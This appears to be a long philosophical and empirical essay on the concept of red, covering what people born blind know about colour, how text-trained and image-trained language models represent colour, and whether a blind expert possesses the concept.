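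According to Lewis's ability reply, Mary cannot recognise red by looking. Being able to do so is one part of mastering the concept, but Putnam could think about elms without being able to recognise one. The reply therefore gives no reason to deny that Mary has the concept, unless having it requires being able to recognise red by sight. In their version of the acquaintance reply, Grzankowski and Tye go further and hold that every thought about red is available to her in principle.

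Defenders of the old-fact reply say that Mary lacks a concept of the experience of seeing red. That concept doesn't apply to tomatoes, which have no experiences, so she might lack it and still have the concept that does. Nida-Rümelin makes this separation less neat, because she applies her distinction to beliefs about the colours of things as well as to beliefs about how they look. She also denies that people with nonphenomenal beliefs about red share a special nonphenomenal concept of it. On her view, they share the way they acquired those beliefs, as members of a community that uses the word. Mary's belief about tomatoes would then depend on other people, much as deferential use does.

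According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Harman goes further and argues that Mary lacks the concept of what it is for an object to be red, and therefore never knew all the facts about colour vision. A similar conclusion follows from the basic equation if we add two assumptions: that nobody has the concept *red* without understanding "looks red", and that nobody understands "looks red" without a phenomenal concept of the experience. Smart would have rejected the first assumption, since he explained "red" by how normal observers sort petals from lettuce leaves, which Mary knows all about. Grzankowski and Tye reject the second because they don't believe there are any concepts Mary has to see red to acquire.

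## What people born blind know about colour

Mary and Marianna are fictional, but many real people have never seen a colour and have lived among people who constantly talk about it. John Locke thought that no amount of explanation would make such a person understand light or colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, recount his example of a blind person who learns to call marigolds "yellow" but thinks the word refers to their texture. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, says in a National Eye Institute news release (2021) that many people still share Locke's intuition. They think a blind person can learn the arbitrary fact that tomatoes are red but will miss any deeper understanding.

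If they are right, people born blind should do well when asked what colour a thing is, and badly on questions that require understanding. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s and found nearly the opposite.

The results make more sense if we separate three kinds of knowledge about colour. The first is which things have which colours, for instance that bananas are yellow. The second is how colours relate to one another, for instance that orange is closer to red than green is. The third is what colour is and does, for instance that people detect it only with their eyes, or that it helps drivers notice a stop sign.

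### Which things have which colours

Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes three experiments in which Judy Kim and colleagues compared 20 adults born blind with 19 sighted adults. The participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Almost all the sighted participants said bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, reports that blind people are similarly divided over whether polar bears are white. Most of them know that school buses are yellow, however. Nobody could work out the colour of a school bus, so someone must have told them. Presumably people mention the colour of school buses more often than the colour of bananas.

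In a 2019 study, Kim, Elli and Bedny gave 20 blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile. The correlation between the two groups' counts was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groupings.

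The blind participants also agreed little with one another about animal colours. On average, one blind participant's colour piles had a correlation of 0.18 with another's, compared with 0.53 among the sighted.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than remembering what sighted people tell them. If they relied mainly on memory, colour should have been the easiest of the three, because sighted people describe animals' colours in a few words that they agree on, but describe shapes in many different ways. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can infer that it has wings and feathers, but you can't infer the colour of its breast. The blind participants' colour piles showed a slight tendency to follow biological relatedness (a correlation of 0.21), while the sighted participants' piles showed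 none. The blind participants may have been inferring colour from the kind of animal, a method that works for shape and texture but not for colour.

Other researchers dispute this account of how blind people learn. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied that people can also learn colours from which words tend to be used together, without anyone stating the colours outright. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, report that when blind and sighted adults matched animals with colours, patterns of word use helped to predict both groups' answers, and predicted the blind group's more strongly. Ostarek and colleagues titled their own reply *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. Whichever way blind people learn, they had not learned the animals' colours at all well.

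Blind people who know a thing's colour may not use that knowledge as sighted people do. In 2007, Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill tested blind people on fruits and vegetables. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them named the colours very accurately, though a few did not. When participants grouped the fruits and vegetables by similarity, colour influenced the groupings of sighted participants but not of blind participants, even those who had correctly said that bananas are yellow.

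This need not be a failure of understanding. Sighted people use colour to pick out a lemon from a bowl of limes, whereas blind people use feel and smell. Similarly, we may know which day of the week some of our friends were born on without thinking to group them by it. Still, Connolly's result shows that two people can both correctly say what colour a banana is, even though colour matters much more to one person's idea of a banana than to the other's.

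### How colours relate to one another

Blind people do much better when the questions are about the colours themselves. Marmor in 1978, Shepard and Cooper in 1992, and Saysani and colleagues in 2018 studied how similar blind people judge different colours to be. Blind adults know that warm colours such as red and orange are similar to each other and unlike cool colours such as blue and green. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they also know that people arrange the colours in a circle.

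Blind people also know many of the associations that colours have. In 2021, Saysani and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to rate colour words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe, and slow to fast. The two groups gave similar answers, for example that red is hot and blue is cold. Unlike the colour-blind Swiss men, Saysani's blind participants had no colour vision, so they must have learned these associations from other people. Campbell and colleagues report that the contexts in which colour words occur predict the ratings of both blind and sighted people, so ordinary talk seems to contain enough information to learn the associations from.

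A subtler test uses the word "redder". It sounds natural to say that one red fruit is redder than another, but odd to say that a red fruit is redder than a blue one. Bedny and Kim, in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults to rate how natural such comparisons sound. As the title indicates, people can compare reds, and even purples, for redness, but not blues. A list of red things would not help with this task, which takes some grasp of the fact that red comes in degrees and shades into neighbouring colours.

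A person can know how the colours are arranged without knowing what they look like, just as someone can learn the order of the stations on a railway line without visiting any of them. People born blind know the order of the colour names but have never seen the colours. Marianna had the opposite problem, since she had seen the four slides but didn't know which one was called "blue".

### What colour is and does

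In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who understood colour better than Locke's blind man, who thinks that "yellow" refers to a texture. Kelli knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Other young blind children know that ideas don't have colours and that a person can look without seeing.

Colour words may nevertheless be harder for blind children to learn. Campbell and colleagues used parents' reports to compare the vocabularies of 36 blind children, aged between one and nearly five, with those of 72 sighted children who knew as many words overall. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see". They were older on average, because most blind children start talking later, but the researchers allowed for age. The parents reported only which words their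 children said, so a child who said "blue" might not yet have known what Kelli knew.

In Kim's 2021 experiments, blind and sighted adults rated how likely it was that two things of the same kind would have the same colour. Both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs probably would, but that two books or two cars might well not. They also rated how likely it was that two people would use a thing for the same purpose. Here both groups gave higher ratings to manufactured objects than to natural ones, so they were not treating natural things as more uniform in every way.

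Participants could have answered the questions about strawberries from memory, so Kim and colleagues also invented objects from a fictional island, including green gems that the islanders used for power and yellow devices that sprayed odourless chemicals around the home. After hearing about one object, participants judged whether the next one of its kind would be the same colour. Blind and sighted participants gave almost identical ratings. With real objects, the blind participants had been somewhat less confident than the sighted that two natural things of the same kind would match, but this difference disappeared with the invented objects. They seem to have lacked information about particular fruits and animals rather than the general principle.

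The groups again gave similar reasons for why things have the colours they do. For natural things, about a third of each group said that they just are that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects whose colour has a function, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions a blind participant who wrongly said that polar bears are black, but sensibly explained that being black helps them absorb heat.

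Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this work in 2025 by asking 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job, by attracting children or distinguishing flavours, but would be useless or distracting on the other. Both groups expected the first kind of object to have more colours. Their estimates correlated with separate ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object, at 0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group.

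The researchers used 40 of the sighted participants as a reference group. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with this group's at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for the other sighted participants. The gap was wider for the differences within pairs, where the correlations were 0.51 for the blind group and 0.86 for the sighted one. Sighted people could remember actual books, and one explained an estimate by saying that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4, a language model trained only on text, also gave roughly similar estimates. The blind participants were attending a convention of the National Federation of the Blind and may be better informed than most, so the results might not hold for every blind adult.

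People born blind seem to come closest to sighted people in knowing what colour is and does, and to fall furthest short in knowing which things have which colours. Locke expected the reverse, because he pictured a blind person collecting isolated facts from sighted people. Such facts are easy to miss or forget, but someone who understands why manufacturers colour things can work out a good deal about objects that nobody has described to them.

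### Where the brain stores colour knowledge

Blind people might still give the same answers as sighted people by using different knowledge. Several research groups have looked for such a difference with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood.

In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (2018), Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues scanned the brains of 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people. They compared words for things that only sight reveals, such as "red" and "rainbow", with words for similar things that blind people can perceive, such as "square" and "rain". In the blind group, the words for purely visual things produced more activity in an upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, an area that also responds to abstract words such as "freedom". In the sighted group, its responses to "rainbow" and "rain" did not differ. Another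 part of the same lobe responded more to "freedom" than to "rainbow" in both groups, so the blind participants' brains were not processing "rainbow" as just another abstract word.

A brain area responds less when it has just processed something similar. Bottini, Ferraro and colleagues (2020) used this effect in *Brain Regions Involved in Conceptual Retrieval in Sighted and Blind People*. Words for similar colours produced it in visual areas at the back of the brain only in sighted people. In people blind from early in life, the effect was stronger in temporal regions, which the researchers take as a sign that blind people rely more on knowledge of words.

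Sighted people also seem to have this second kind of knowledge. In *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, Lu, Wang and Bi (2023) summarise their group's earlier findings that a visual area towards the back of the brain holds knowledge of objects' colours only in people who have seen colours, whereas the upper anterior temporal lobe holds it in both blind and sighted people. If so, a sighted person who knows that roses are red has two separate forms of that knowledge, one from seeing and one from language.

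The two stores also appear to depend on each other. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) scanned 33 stroke patients while they looked at grey pictures of fruits and vegetables and judged whether each one is normally red. Patients with more damage to the connection between the visual colour area and the language region in the anterior temporal lobe had weaker traces of colour knowledge in the visual area, and did worse on tests of what colour things are. Yet all the patients could still match the word "red" to a red patch. So even sighted people may depend partly on language to know that bananas are yellow.

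Some brain responses to visual words hardly depend on sight. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024) scanned 21 blind and 22 sighted people while they judged how similar pairs of words were. Verbs for giving off light, such as "sparkle", produced a distinctive pattern of activity in both groups, in a brain region that deals with events.

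These scans can locate what blind and sighted people share, and the colour-similarity results fit the idea that seeing gives sighted people something extra. But where knowledge is stored doesn't determine which concept it belongs to. A person who learned about elms from books and a person who learned by climbing them may well store their knowledge in different parts of the brain, yet both can think about elms.

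### The look of red

In nearly all the behavioural experiments, participants respond with words, ratings or piles of cards, and researchers judge their success by comparing their answers with sighted people's. Mary could have matched the sighted group perfectly before she left her room, so a perfect score would not show that someone knows what red looks like. Nor does a poor score have to mean that someone lacks this knowledge, since a sighted person who had never come across a flamingo might put it in the wrong pile.

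Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who were born blind or lost their sight early, and 17 sighted people, to rate 100 Dutch nouns from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience each thing through each of the senses. They asked about people in general because they assumed that blind participants would answer 0 for sight if asked about themselves. The average rating for sight was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, which was not a statistically significant difference. The blind group's sight ratings therefore record what they know about other people's responses, which is also what Tom's list contained. But the blind group rated touch higher than the sighted group did (3.35 against 2.74), so their own experience seems to have affected even their answers about people in general.

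Touch gives blind people direct experience of many properties that sighted people usually learn about by looking. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, call such properties "remappable". A blind person who holds a lemon becomes acquainted, in Russell's sense, with its shape but not with its colour, which has no counterpart in touch or hearing. Even the verb "to see" may be partly remappable. In their experiment, hand position during memorisation affected how well blind participants, but not sighted ones, remembered phrases such as "to see a guitar". But the blind participants did better with their hands behind their backs, and the researchers had expected them to do worse, so it isn't clear what the result means.

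These experiments don't refute all of Locke's claim. He was wrong if understanding yellow means knowing what sort of property it is, how it relates to other colours and why things have it, because blind people can know all of that. But the experiments are no evidence against him if it means having an idea of yellow that only the eyes can supply. Alfonso Caramazza, who worked on the 2018 scanning study, accepts this limit in an interview published by Medical Xpress (2019), saying that scientists don't know how to address private experience. But he insists that blind people know what "red" means, in the way that everyone comes to know what "justice" means.

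The comparison between red and justice is apt in one respect, since people learn about both largely by talking. But most people can also see red, whereas nobody perceives justice with a special sense organ, so we all have to learn about it in much the same way.

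## What language models trained on text know about colour

People born blind learn about colour from what others tell them, but they can also handle coloured objects. A language model trained only on text has only words to learn from. It is a program that learns from an enormous quantity of writing to predict missing or upcoming words, so whatever it gets right about colour must somehow be present in the way people write.

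### How writing carries colour

Much of this information is indirect. Van Paridon and Lupyan traced it in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* by training a simple program on a large collection of fiction. The program gave each word a vector, a long list of numbers, and adjusted the numbers so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. They then checked, for example, whether the vector for "blue" was closer to the vector for "cold" or "hot". Across nine colour words and 17 scales of this kind, the words' positions helped to predict the ratings that Saysani's blind and sighted participants had given.

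Next they deleted parts of the text and trained the program again. Deleting sentences that contain both a colour word and a word from the scale, such as "the fire was red hot", didn't matter. The predictions became much weaker when they deleted sentences containing words that link a colour to the scale. They had found these words by asking students what goes with both "white" and "cold", or both "yellow" and "ripe", and got answers such as "snow" and "banana". This deletion removed 31% of the text, but the loss of text alone can't explain the effect, because a different deletion removed 80% and weakened the predictions less. One sentence about cold seaside air moved "blue" towards "cold" without mentioning blue, presumably because so many other sentences connect blue with the sea.

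A simple program can learn people's colour associations from text. *Learning about color from language* reports that word vectors trained on fiction predicted these associations better than GPT-4, a far larger model.

In the same way, text can reflect which colours are similar. Few writers state that orange is more like red than like blue, but "red" and "orange" both appear with flames, sunsets and autumn leaves, and "blue" mostly doesn't. A program that tracks the contexts of words will therefore tend to put "red" and "orange" close together.

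### Comparing two maps of four colours

To find out how much of the layout a model has picked up, researchers compare its arrangement of colour words with people's arrangement of the colours. Suppose people rate how alike four colours look, from 0 to 10, and we measure how similar a model's vectors for the four words are, from 0 to 1. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Pair | People | Model |
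|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 8 | 0.81 |
| orange and yellow | 7 | 0.74 |
| red and yellow | 4 | 0.70 |
| red and blue | 3 | 0.72 |
| orange and blue | 2 | 0.50 |
| yellow and blue | 1 | 0.58 |

The two scales have different units, so the comparison uses only the order of the rows. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of rows, the same row has the more similar colours for both the people and the model. The order differs in the other two pairs, where the model places red closer to blue than to yellow, and blue closer to yellow than to orange. Subtracting the 2 disagreements from the 13 agreements and dividing by 15 gives a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.73. This measure is 1 when the orders match completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

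Red and blue look very different, but they are often the colours of rival teams and parties, so their names occur in similar sentences. This could lead a model to make the first mistake.

Researchers can also fit a formula that converts a word's vector into a position in a colour space, then test it on colours left out of the fitting. They usually use CIELAB, which has one coordinate each for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow, and places colours further apart the more different they look. This test is more lenient because the formula can use the few numbers in a vector that relate to colour and ignore the rest.

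Both tests concern only how the colours are related. If every colour looked to someone the way its opposite looks to everyone else, that person could still rate red and orange as similar and get a high score.

### Early results

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues applied both tests to BERT and two similar models, all small by current standards. They used a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and compared the vectors for the 18 most common names with the average positions of the samples that people gave those names. When BERT processed the words in ordinary sentences, its best rank correlation was 0.26. That is weak, but when the researchers shuffled the colours, the models' scores were no longer distinguishable from chance.

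The fitted formula did much better with BERT's vectors, scoring up to 0.76. The score is the share of the variation in colour that the formula explained, minus the share it explained after the researchers scrambled the colours. Counts of which words occur near each other scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on this test, so BERT's more elaborate training added little, although Abdou and colleagues conclude that BERT captures the layout markedly better than simpler methods do. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

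In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked how much help a text-trained model needs to connect its words with something outside language. They gave models a few examples that matched colour words with numerical colour codes. Only the largest model could then match words and codes for colours that the examples hadn't covered. Its situation was roughly the reverse of Marianna's, because it had already learned how colour words relate to one another and needed only a few examples to link them to the codes.

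In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked models how similar two colours are. The answers matched human judgements closely enough to recover the colour wheel. But the researchers identified colours by hex codes, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. A model given such a code has something like a reading from Tom's light meter, and may be able to work out similarities by arithmetic.

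### Inside the models of 2026

A language model processes text in layers, each of which revises the vectors from the one before, so researchers can repeat the comparison at every layer. Singh and Chopra (2026) did this with four models in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*. The colours formed a circle resembling the human colour wheel. The circle was clearest in the early-to-middle layers and then degraded. Singh and Chopra warn that a matching layout isn't evidence of human-like perception.

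They also used hex codes, so some of the circle may come from the numbers in the codes rather than from anything the models had learned about the words "red" and "orange". When they had models describe a certain dark red, one of the descriptions was "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is what the code specifies.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) avoided this problem by using people's descriptions of colours. It used about 8,500 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and about 21,000 fanciful ones, such as "garden's darkest night". The models' representations matched CIELAB only weakly, mostly scoring between 0 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match peaked in the first few layers and had fallen by about 80% by the last. Descriptions that contained a basic colour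 word, such as "bright red", matched three to four times better than those without one, such as "dull teal".

The layouts for different languages resembled each other much more than they resembled CIELAB, especially in the early layers. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a shared geometry that reflects how people talk about colours more than how colours look.

Using the vectors from an early layer of one model, a simple classifier could still tell warm colours from cool ones 96.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those vectors therefore contained information about hue, but hue wasn't the main thing that made the vectors for two descriptions similar. The fading in later layers may not be a loss of knowledge, since those layers prepare the prediction of the next word, which rarely depends on exactly how similar two colours look.

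### Sensory features and colour metaphors

Colour is one of many features that people learn about partly through their senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four models. The ratings covered non-sensory features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, as well as how much people experience it through each sense or through actions with each part of the body.

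The study tested whether models agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The models fell short in 12 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory features, 20 of 24 for the senses, and 18 of 20 for actions. So models seem to learn from text that flowers are pleasant more easily than they learn how much people use their hands or noses to experience them.

Two of the four models, GPT-4 and Gemini, were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on features closely linked to sight, and the strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini and its text-only predecessor, the figure was 26%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help. But GPT-4 also almost closed a very large gap on taste, which a model can learn little about from pictures, so it was probably better than GPT-3.5 in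 other ways too.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, testing image-trained models against the text-only models they were built from. They wrote 1,400 questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell, such as whether burgundy is more purplish or more orangish than red. Four image-trained models scored on average only 2.3 percentage points higher than their text-only counterparts. The best model of any kind scored 69%, against 86% for people. Newer models would probably do better, but a similar comparison would be needed to show whether images were the reason.

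Colour metaphors may be a harder test, because a new metaphor has no established meaning to look up. *Statistical or Embodied* compared people with ordinary colour vision, colour-blind people, painters and GPT. Stanford (2025) reports that colour-blind people and those with ordinary colour vision associated very similar colours with invented words and abstract concepts, and agreed more with each other than with GPT-3.5. According to USC Chan, the school of one of the researchers, the model often failed on unfamiliar metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy", and when asked to invert an association, as in "the opposite of green". Painters were the most likely to explain new metaphors by drawing on experience of colour.

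The researchers conclude from these results that experience of colour contributes to understanding metaphors about it. They may be right, but painters also read and talk about colour more than most people do. Blind adults can work out the opposite of green because they know that the colours form a circle, so this failure looks more like a weakness in GPT-3.5's reasoning. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how much people associate concepts with particular colours correlate strongly with people's own ratings. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so this result doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

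### What blind people have besides words

Text-only models and people born blind both depend on language for their knowledge of colour, but the models use far more of it. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Blind children hear a tiny fraction of that and still learn what kind of property colour is, so something else must help them learn it.

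Blind people get some help with colour words from their other senses. A blind cook choosing between a red pepper and a green one can hold both, taste that one is sweeter, and ask a sighted friend which is which. The cook can then connect the word "red" to the particular pepper they are discussing, whereas a text-only model can connect it only to other words. Speed and colleagues point out that touch can't always make up for missing sight, since some animals are too dangerous or too far away to handle, and that language is then a likely source of knowledge. But they report that word statistics predict only roughly which sense people use to experience a thing.

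Russell held that we understand a description only if we are acquainted with its parts. A blind person can think of red as "the quality of surfaces that people detect with their eyes", and is acquainted with surfaces through touch. It isn't clear that a text-only model is acquainted with anything, so by Russell's standard it might not know red even by description. The models' successes show that language contains enough information to produce many of the right answers about colour, but not that blind people arrive at those answers in the same way.

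### Told to answer as a colour-blind viewer

Leading models now take images as well as text, so researchers can also ask the reverse question, whether a model that distinguishes colours can answer like a person who doesn't. In October 2026, Chen tested this in *Telling Is Not Seeing* with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

The models had to put 15 coloured caps in order of hue, much as Jameson and Hurvich's dichromats did. People with normal colour vision put the caps in a smooth circle. Colour-blind people confuse certain hues, so a line joining the caps in the order they choose cuts back and forth across the circle, in a direction that depends on which kind of cone is missing. Chen took the typical directions from published results for 39 colour-blind people. Each model ordered 20 layouts as a red-blind viewer would, 20 as a green-blind viewer would and 20 as a blue-blind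 viewer would. A layout counted as correct if the cuts ran in the right direction for that type.

All three models ordered the caps normally and scored 0 out of 60 when they weren't told to answer as someone else. When Chen told them which type of colour blindness they had and which cone was missing, Opus scored 44, Gemini 37 and Sol 13. Opus and Gemini got all 20 green-blind layouts right, but Opus got only 7 of the red-blind ones and Gemini only 2, because they usually gave the green-blind order instead. Chen then altered the colours to imitate what each type of viewer can distinguish, without mentioning colour blindness, and the models scored between 54 and 59.

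A description of the viewer can be enough to produce the right order, even without the altered colours. Chen also tried a textbook rule, which orders the caps along the one dimension of colour that a given type of viewer can still see. The rule needs only the name of the type, and it scored 60. The models failed to work out the right order from what they had been given.

The altered colours already lacked the differences that red-blind people miss, and the models sorted what was left, so their high scores don't show that they knew what red-blind people see, either. Ines could do the same with altered caps, but she might well struggle to put ordinary caps in the red-blind order.

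An earlier test had a similar result. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the dotted plates that Nordby could sometimes read by their gloss. On one plate, people with normal vision see an 8 and people with red-green colour blindness typically see a 3. GPT-4o gave the normal-vision answer on 90.5% of the plates that have one. No model scored above 24% when told to answer as a red-blind or green-blind person, although the models could describe colour blindness correctly.

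Chen found the same gap with blurred vision. Telling 14 models that they had poor eyesight didn't make them worse at naming objects in sharp photographs, but blurring the photographs did. Yet when Chen asked the three leading models to estimate how well people with such eyesight would do, they predicted a drop in accuracy 80 to 98% as large as the one researchers had measured in people. The models knew the response by description well enough to predict it, but not to produce it themselves. Tom is in a similar position when he predicts that people will call a tile red.

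### What a camera adds

A digital camera measures red, green and blue light at each point in a scene. A model given the camera's images can compare these measurements, something Nordby could do only crudely with his salad bowl. It can sort an eleventh tile without anyone naming the tile's colour.

Vision-language models name typical colours well. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on the colour samples from a classic study of human colour naming. On 111 typical colours, their names matched people's 83 to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330, which includes many dull and in-between shades, they matched the names given by two computer models of human naming only 64 to 83% of the time. The names also depended on which language model the developers had connected to the visual part, so the visual input was only one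 influence on the answer.

Training on images may also bring a model's arrangement of colours closer to the human one. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of sixteen networks, in which CLIP came closest to people's judgements of how similar colours are. CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions, so language may have contributed to this result too.

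None of this settles whether red looks like anything to a model with a camera, since the packing machine can also sort tomatoes by colour. A model's descriptions of how things look are weak evidence too, because they may be based on what it has learned about people. Chen showed the three leading models visual illusions, such as equal lines that look unequal. The models' own answers showed only 1 to 20% of the effect that the illusions have on people, but their estimates of people's answers showed 65 to 85% of it.

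According to Smart's account of "This is red", a model with a good enough camera would have everything it needs to understand the sentence, since it could pick out what normal observers pick out. A camera does let a model recognise red things, but the ability on Lewis's list is recognising an *experience* of red, and a model can sort tomatoes perfectly without our knowing whether it has any experience to recognise.

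## Whether a blind expert has the concept of red

Suppose that Tom, blind since birth, is the world's leading expert on colour. He knows everything that Mary, the scientist who has never seen colour, learned in her room. He also has an infallible colour meter, which Nordby lacked. When he points it at a tomato, a voice in his ear names the exact shade. Paint companies consult him when their sighted staff disagree. When Tom says "This tomato is red", he is always right. Is he thinking the same thing as Ines when she looks at the tomato and says those words?

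Philosophers who disagree about whether a blind expert has the concept of red mostly agree on what a concept is. It is a component of thoughts, so the same concept can occur in the thought that tomatoes are red and the thought that blood is red. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, distinguishes a person's concept from their *conception*, which is all the beliefs they associate with it. Tom's conception of red is much richer than Ines's in most respects. By a standard test, two concepts differ if a rational person could accept a thought containing one of them and doubt the thought we get by swapping in the other. *Red* and *the colour of ripe tomatoes* pass this test because someone could rationally wonder whether ripe tomatoes are red. The philosophers disagree about what a thinker must do or undergo to have a concept at all.

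### If experience is required

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) defines each concept by its possession condition. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, explains the reasoning: once we have a correct account of what it takes to grasp a concept, there is nothing further to say about its nature. So every definition has the same form:

*F is the unique concept C such that, to have C, a thinker must meet condition A.*

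To meet condition A for the concept *and*, a thinker must find it *primitively* compelling to infer "p and q" from "p" and "q", and to infer each part from "p and q". "Primitively" means that she hasn't derived these steps from anything else and doesn't need to check them against anything else.

For *red*, the condition is about beliefs that a thinker forms by looking. The central part of it, slightly simplified, is:

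*Red is the concept C such that, to have C, a thinker must be disposed to believe "that is C" of a thing she sees when her experience presents it as red.*

Roughly, she finds "that is red" compelling when the thing looks red to her. Ludwig notes that Peacocke uses a disposition to believe here rather than primitive compellingness. That choice suits colour, because a sensible person who knows the lighting is odd won't trust how things look.

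The condition for having the concept *red* uses the word "red", and Ludwig wonders how many concepts we could define in this way without presupposing them. Peacocke had earlier tried to avoid this circle with a new term, *red′*, for the quality that visual experience has when we see red things. Michael Smith objects in *Peacocke on red and red′* that this doesn't yield a definition of *red*, although it may correctly describe the concept's role. A correct description of that role is enough for Tom's case.

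Tom doesn't meet the condition, because he believes "that is red" when the voice tells him so, and nothing ever looks red to him. Gilbert Harman came to the same conclusion about blind people in a passage that Ball quotes. Harman thinks a person with the full concept must form the belief as a "natural and immediate consequence of seeing something red".

Immediacy can't be all that Tom lacks, though. Suppose surgeons replace the meter's voice with a direct connection to his brain. When he points the meter at a tomato, he now finds himself believing that it is red, without any experience of colour. Something similar happens in blindsight, where people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to things they have no experience of seeing. Ivanov (2016), in *Observational Concepts and Experience*, imagines a complete form of it, in which a person sorts shapes as well as someone with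 poor eyesight but sees nothing. If she can use information about shape in every way a sighted person can, it is hard to say what experience would add to her concepts.

Ivanov answers that having a basic concept of a colour or shape involves knowing what the concept stands for. An attentive person who sees a vermilion thing in good light can come to know what vermilion is, or at least enough of what is essential to it. The rewired Tom would have only a reliable signal that some property or other was present.

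But Tom knows a great deal about which property redness is. If it is a way of reflecting light, as Pettit assumes, Tom knows its nature better than Ines does. Ivanov's argument works only if colours are essentially the way they look. Many people find that obvious, and the view that the concept requires experience has wide support. According to *Thought and Experience*, even critics of Locke's general theory often accept that we can acquire concepts of sensory qualities, such as red and pain, only through experience.

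The requirement has an awkward consequence for disagreements between blind and sighted people. Suppose that Ines, who has forgotten that she is wearing tinted glasses, says that tile 6 is not red, and Tom, who is blind, says that it is. They seem to contradict each other, but if Tom lacks the concept *red*, his belief must be something else, perhaps that tile 6 is the colour sighted people call "red". That belief doesn't contradict hers, because she could agree with him about what people say and still think that they are wrong about this tile.

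A defender can reply that the two beliefs still conflict, because both concepts stand for the same property. If one astronomer believes that the evening star has a moon and another believes that the morning star has none, they can't both be right. But the astronomers might not realise they disagree until they learn that the two stars are the same planet. Tom and Ines know straight away that they disagree, and they know how to settle the matter. The obvious explanation is that they share a public word and both mean by it what other people mean.

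### If deference is enough

In *Individualism and the Mental*, Burge argues that what a person thinks depends partly on their community. Much philosophy assumes that it depends only on facts about that person, an approach Burge calls individualistic. The patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh comes from this paper. He is ignorant, and he accepts the doctor's correction immediately. In 1986 Burge described a more stubborn character who isn't ignorant.

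Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* retells the story and names the man Albert. Albert speaks excellent English, knows what people say about sofas, and can pick out a sofa as well as anyone. After some reflection, he begins to doubt that sofas are furniture. He comes to think they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse under much weight. He admits that people have sat on a few, but he blames most memories of sofa-sitting on a widespread delusion.

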